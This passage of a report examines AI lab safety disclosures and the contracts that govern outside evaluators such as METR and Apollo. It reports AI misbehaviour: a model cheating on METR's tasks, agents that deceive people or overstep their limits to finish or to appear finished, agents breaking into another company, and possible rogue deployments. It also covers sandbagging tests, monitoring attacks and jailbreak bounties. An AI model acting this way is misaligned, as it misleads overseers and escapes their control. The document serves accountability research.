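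| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | D | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | D | D- |
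| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None commissioned | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | D | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | D | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No public mention | Not graded | F |

Meta named eight organisations as testers, more than any other company, but still got a D+. Four of them worked on biosecurity, and their work included helping to design tests, which is different from checking tests that Meta had already run.

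The lower grades for Anthropic and OpenAI don't prove that their testing got worse, because the experts were judging newer models and the panel had a new member. But there was less evidence in one respect, since no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without help from the AI. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but relied on other tests for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since the system card for GPT-5. Readers must therefore guess whether results for an older model also apply to its successor.

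One expert complained that the labs define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. This limits what a count of documents can show, because a lab can report fully on every risk it selected and still leave out an important one. For example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests of whether their models could manipulate people. OpenAI mentioned no such test in its documents for GPT-5.5, so readers can't tell whether it ran one.

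Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults, add less to public knowledge than their prominence might suggest. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5.5. Participants in both programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's covers all findings. The programmes may well improve the safeguards, but the public doesn't learn how often attackers succeeded.

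### What the labs answered about outside tests

Much of the information about testers comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to the companies. In the July 2025 edition, the institute asked whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before its release. xAI answered no. OpenAI answered yes for its model o3 and named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

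Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, also chose "yes", but explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. Anyone counting the "yes" answers would have recorded this plan as a completed test. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests.

Five of the eight companies in the index answered its December 2025 survey. Cumming (2025) welcomed their responses in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. In 2026, five of the nine companies then in the index answered. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index's first edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all said they had commissioned outside tests.

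The survey defines an independent organisation as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. By that definition, OpenAI's "yes" applies to only some of the testers it listed. Asked about each tester's independence, OpenAI named only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, and METR had chosen not to test GPT-5.5 directly. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment doesn't depend on the findings. Companies in other industries pay their auditors too, so payment alone is a weak reason to dismiss a test, but readers should know about it.

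*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. It proposes a standard format for reporting this information. Evaluators are therefore partly responsible for the lack of detail and could fix some of it without more access.

In the survey, OpenAI also said that outside testers finished only after many of its own teams were using the model, so a new model could cause harm inside the company before any outsider had completed an assessment. Meta said that its outside tests came before broad internal use. The institute's summary leaves out Meta's answer and describes OpenAI as the only company to have disclosed the timing of its outside tests.

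### Scores for transparency

The other long-running count covers far more than safety. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), produced by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) with researchers from other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, training data and the effects of their products. Kevin Klyman of Stanford, who co-wrote the index, started a job at Google in October 2025. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the team had finalised all the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

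The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM got 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, both improved considerably.

The 17-point fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index in 2025, and their scores average less than 22. Without these four companies, the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The team also added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which gives the latest average as 40, also advises caution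 in interpreting the drop because the criteria changed.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team compiled reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared their own the year before. The team could use only public information, whereas a company can disclose something new in its own report. This may explain part of Mistral's 37-point drop, although declining to answer is also a way of being less open.

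Rankings within a single year are better evidence because every company is scored on the same indicators. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025, Meta was last and OpenAI second to last, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. AI21 Labs had risen to first among the six and Anthropic to second, even though Anthropic had not written its own report.

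A company's score doesn't show how well it has tested its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, yet both publish detailed results of tests for dangerous capabilities. They rank second and third in the AI Safety Index, which doesn't include IBM.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were all in the bottom half for transparency, although each had released models whose weights anyone could download. Outsiders with the weights can run many tests without the developer's permission, which they can't do with only a system card. But the weights don't show what the developer tested before release or how it decided to respond to the results.

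The transparency scores are also ageing. As of October 2026, the latest edition was from 2025. It assessed OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Each company has since released newer models, so the scores describe past practice.

### Late and missing documents

An annual score can also hide delays. A system card published weeks after a model's release may earn the same points as one published on the day, but it is less useful because people are already using the model and outsiders have lost the chance to raise objections before the release.

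Google released both the model card and the technical report for Gemini 2.5 considerably late, according to Stanford HAI. British lawmakers raised the delay as an issue because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time.

Both companies have since published more. Meta's safety and preparedness report for Muse Spark covers biological, chemical and cyber risks and the risk of losing control of a model. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests. Google told the institute that it regarded Gemini 3 Pro as its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. Google therefore decides when a model has changed enough to need a full report, and outsiders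 can't easily judge that decision without the report.

Other developers publish much less. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 reports that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but sets no formal threshold for these risks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, so readers can't check whether those companies follow their own rules.

### Practices that the documents miss

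An index of published documents can miss external reviews that took place. The AI Safety Index found no mention of an independent review for any of the nine companies' flagship models, but METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports and assessed internal models from four of the companies. These reviews fell outside the indicator, which was tied to the documents for one public model from each company. The index also notes that Anthropic's safety framework provides for external reviews of its risk reports. The entry "Not Mentioned" therefore describes the documents accurately, but it doesn't mean that nobody outside the companies had examined their evidence.

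Companies also keep some safeguards secret for good reasons. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much they spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Labs with excellent security could therefore look the same as labs with poor security.

The experts who grade companies have interpreted such silence differently. When they assessed how companies treat whistleblowers, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Giving silent companies low grades encourages disclosure, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyers do, but the grade then measures how much a company has published as well as how safely it behaves.

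Publishing a safety document doesn't show that a company follows it. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to treat official reports as truthful. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all have safety frameworks, so they would look the same in a count of documents. But in the 2026 survey, only Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented. Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and neither listed the missing parts. OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These are all self-assessments, and only an auditor with access to internal records could tell whether Google DeepMind has done more than the others or has rated itself more generously.

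The survey also asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had. OpenAI's answer is unclear because its column contains a reply about Gemini, apparently printed there by mistake. Google DeepMind said it had trained Gemini 3.1 Pro further after the tests, which made very minor changes to the model. The model card didn't mention these changes, though they may have had no effect on safety.

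## What contracts let outside evaluators see and publish

Outside evaluators can check some of the claims that a lab's documents don't settle, but only on terms agreed with the lab. Those terms show what the lab could withhold from an evaluator or cut from a report, but not how often it does so.

### Tests before release

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that opened with a note on its independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

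That right mattered because METR's own measurements were inconclusive. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on OpenAI's reports of incidents inside the company. Without OpenAI's consent, METR might have had little to publish except an unreliable measurement.

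METR defended the arrangement. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It argued that labs can share more technical detail with evaluators who won't pass it on, and that both sides benefit from trying such evaluations before formal oversight adds friction. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

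The defence is credible for this report, since METR voluntarily disclosed the least flattering term in its contract. But the findings were largely reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to withhold approval. An informal understanding is most likely to break down over a damaging result, and readers see only the reports a lab has approved.

A month earlier, OpenAI had recommended in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that evaluators' reports describe the exact system tested, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the checks for cheating. Many of the vague claims that Chaudhury found would fail this standard. However, OpenAI made disclosure of these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and set no limits on that exception.

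### Time and access

Evaluators can also disclose limits on their time and access. AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the property in question. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that it had received four business days for an evaluation instead of the agreed five. Such work often needs at least 20. A reader who knows this will put less weight on a failure to find danger, even if the lab did nothing to influence the report.

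Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faults in those tests and rerun them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish time, access to the model and information about it, and combine the last two into three access levels.

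| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, sometimes with the model's chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
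| AL3 | White-box: full access, including internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

These levels describe only what evaluators are given to work with, unlike the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't explain what those standards mean.

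On this scale, METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, but couldn't examine the model's internal activity. Yet it knew much more than a customer would, because OpenAI had answered a questionnaire and described internal incidents. Evaluators can therefore know much more about a model than their access level suggests.

Evaluators who see only a model's answers can miss reasons to be cautious about a reassuring test result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if good scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports in its playbook that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition.

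Results also depend on how much computing power evaluators can use. When the UK institute raised the limit for a set of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A lab that gives evaluators little time or computing power can therefore get a more reassuring result without editing the report.

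### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that the lab followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. He also wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control".

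OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". None of these phrases specified what an evaluator could open, whom it could interview or who would make the final decision on redactions.

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first partner, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards from inside the lab. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the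 deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other labs and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. It said this was justified because the task was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. The letter said that, at a minimum, a frontier lab should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

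Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture, a practice dedicated to Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The evaluation fee could meet the letter's terms, which allow payment that doesn't depend on the result. But a firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude could lose business if its evaluators found something alarming.

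METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are weaker than a fee or a sales partnership, but they give METR a reason to publish its evidence where it can, not only its conclusions.

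### The dispute over editorial control

The terms under negotiation were less generous than the September promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed beyond that point.

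Both labs disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, and that it had made this clear to them. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

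These replies still allow the labs a lot of control. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's answer doesn't specify how much it can treat as confidential, and almost any finding about an unreleased model rests on confidential information. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with, so the terms aren't evidence that a lab wants to bury bad news. But a promise of editorial independence needs a contract that overrides them.

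A lab can influence evaluators even if it cuts nothing from their reports. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, therefore also asked for protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff privately, publish on time, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

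### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day, Anthropic announced terms that gave METR much of this. METR's six embedded evaluators would have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld material.

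Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

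These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can still veto outside findings on a claim such as "no meaningful help with biological weapons". Some caution is reasonable, because a careless report could help an attacker. But a duty to redact hazardous details would address that danger without letting Anthropic block the conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

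Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are stricter than some of its agreements with them. According to Clubic, the criteria are expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. Evaluators in the lowest tier aren't free to publish, and Accenture's sales partnership is hard to reconcile with the independence criterion. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage.

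Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. METR's rights come from a contract with the company it examines, whereas bank examiners get their authority from the state, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs people inside the lab who will talk to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

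OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures. The alleged violations included passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which summarises the original report in The Wall Street Journal. In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

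The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

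Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers shared or with whom. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, even to a trustworthy recipient. But in both accounts, contact with outside safety groups was part of the dispute. Employees who don't know what OpenAI lets them share now have a reason to tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. The researchers warned of this effect in their letter and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

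### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding in the three-week attack on its monitoring system, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations and expected more openness in future ones. These terms were more restrictive than the standard practice OpenAI had described to Reuters earlier in October.

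On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a great deal.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may see relevant code, training data, records of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and intermediate versions of models, but OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

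OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that OpenAI can have supporting evidence removed, which could stop others from checking how Apollo reached those conclusions. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

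The rules on interviews are tighter, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes the terms at length. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can't publish what employees say unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

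Apollo's right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. In Dye's model, a firm can stay silent without revealing that it is withholding something, because outsiders don't know whether it has anything to disclose. Apollo's report would remove that protection. The right doesn't protect an employee who wants to speak without OpenAI's knowledge.

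METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and will receive intermediate versions of the model, records of training and tests, and monitoring data. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. OpenAI says in a footnote that the work on the training run is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

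Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. OpenAI and Transluce plan another eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work could make models safer, though it is closer to technical consulting than to an audit.

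### Objections to the November terms

The main objection is that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

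OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims.

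The missing Slack access matters because staff messages may show that someone objected or that a test went wrong, while a formal document records the decision the lab reached. An evaluator who sees only the documents OpenAI has selected for an agreed question may answer that question correctly without learning that a different one mattered more.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Different terms could be sensible if each assessor got what its task required. OpenAI's power to choose both the assessors and the employees they interview is the more serious problem. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises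 are largely public.

As thezvi points out, none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although Amodei had put this first among an embedded evaluator's tasks. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, because it would cover release decisions.

Apollo accepts some of the criticism. It calls the pilot an ambitious first step but argues that independent evaluators need the same access as an employee, including to records that a lab might prefer to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. For example, a model might score well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because the lab trained it to do well on that test. Training data could show whether this happened.

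### The agreements compared

The table sets out the main terms. "Not stated" means that the public accounts of an agreement don't settle the point.

| Agreement | Who pays | Access | Main exclusions | Lab's approval to publish | Redaction | Right to contest redactions publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, with free access from OpenAI | Final and "railfree" versions; chain of thought; answers to questions | Deep access to internal systems | Required | OpenAI could block risk conclusions based on non-public information | Not stated |
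| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | METR takes no fee; Redwood's funding not stated | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Not stated | Public summary only | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | No; they could not independently disclose redactions |
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as announced; details unsettled | Not stated | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Not stated | Not stated |
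| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | Material for a narrow review of chemical and biological risk | Matters outside the review | Required | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Roughly equal to internal risk assessment teams | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Not required; no veto over findings | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes, without revealing the content |
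| Apollo at OpenAI | Not stated | Code, data and models relevant to four claims; approved staff | Material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons; Slack | Not required for its conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | METR | One large training run and its monitoring records | Other training runs; Slack | Not stated | Confidential information | Not stated |
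| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Selected models, alignment tests, safety documents and researchers | Slack; anything OpenAI has not approved | Cannot publish results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Models and training runs, for interpretability work | Slack | Not stated | Confidential information | Not stated |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest on both access and publication. It is the only one that clearly prevents the lab from vetoing publication and lets the evaluator challenge redactions in public. METR's terms at OpenAI are narrower, so the difference depends on what each lab was willing to grant, not only on the evaluator's reputation or competence.

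For three of OpenAI's four assessors, readers don't know who is paying. Stating the source of the money would cost the labs no secrets.

### The case for confidentiality

Labs have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues explain that a skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Evaluators who study a safety filter may learn how to get around it, and a malicious one could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Attackers could also use what evaluators learn if it leaked. An evaluator who works with several labs might unintentionally pass useful knowledge to a rival.

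To protect their secrets, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. Observation could protect secrets but would discourage frank interviews. Few people are qualified to do these evaluations, so a ban on working at two labs would make evaluators harder to find. It would also make the labs' practices harder to compare.

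Anthropic and METR chose a different safeguard, in which the embedded team works under binding agreements and doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. In February 2026, METR had also published its general approach to protecting confidential information. Other industries limit leaks with secure reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of every file a visitor opens. Charnock and colleagues think such measures could probably contain the risks of wider access, though the measures take staff time that labs may be reluctant to spare.

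These measures protect information while an evaluator is using it, but they can't determine what should be published afterwards. The evidence that matters most for judging a risk may also be the most valuable to a competitor. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic cut a lot from the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that explaining the cause of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

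His argument has some force. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it would add to the danger METR was warning about. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR acknowledging that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers therefore have METR's judgment without much of the evidence for it. A second evaluator with the same access could test that judgment and publish only whether it agreed, which would give the public a check on METR without revealing the methods to competitors.

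## What outside reviewers found in unpublished evidence

Outside reviewers who have read a lab's unpublished evidence have mostly agreed with the lab that the risk was low, but often for different reasons than the lab gave. The most detailed examples come from METR, which assessed four companies together in early 2026 and has written five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. METR's questions also led Anthropic to find mistakes in what it had told METR or the public.

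### A pilot at four companies

A system card usually appears when a lab releases a model, so it reveals little about models that only the lab's staff use. For its pilot Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed companies instead of releases. It studied the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The work had four stages:

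1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what they could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it.

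METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on incidents that companies had reported to METR privately, published incidents, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A single lab could describe the same pattern in its own models, but readers wouldn't know whether the cause was that company's training or something common to the industry.

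### What the pilot left out

METR warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, readers would still see four names. They can therefore infer almost nothing from a company's absence from the list, as in Dye's model.

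METR's reviews of Anthropic in March and May 2026 had better terms in this one respect. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto publication altogether, but METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report. As a result, people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

The companies in the pilot could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported key claims, and METR did not flag them. METR's statement that nothing else important was missing therefore provides less assurance than it may seem to.

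METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. This is close to ordinary editorial care. Readers probably lost more from its decision to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. Readers of a joint conclusion about four companies can't tell whether one is much worse than the rest, which a regulator or a large customer would want to know.

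METR says it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the offer of a silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure to the assessor and to the public.

### Criticising a lab's case or building a new one

The pilot was METR's own risk assessment, while its work on Anthropic's risk reports was external review. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the two kinds of work separately.

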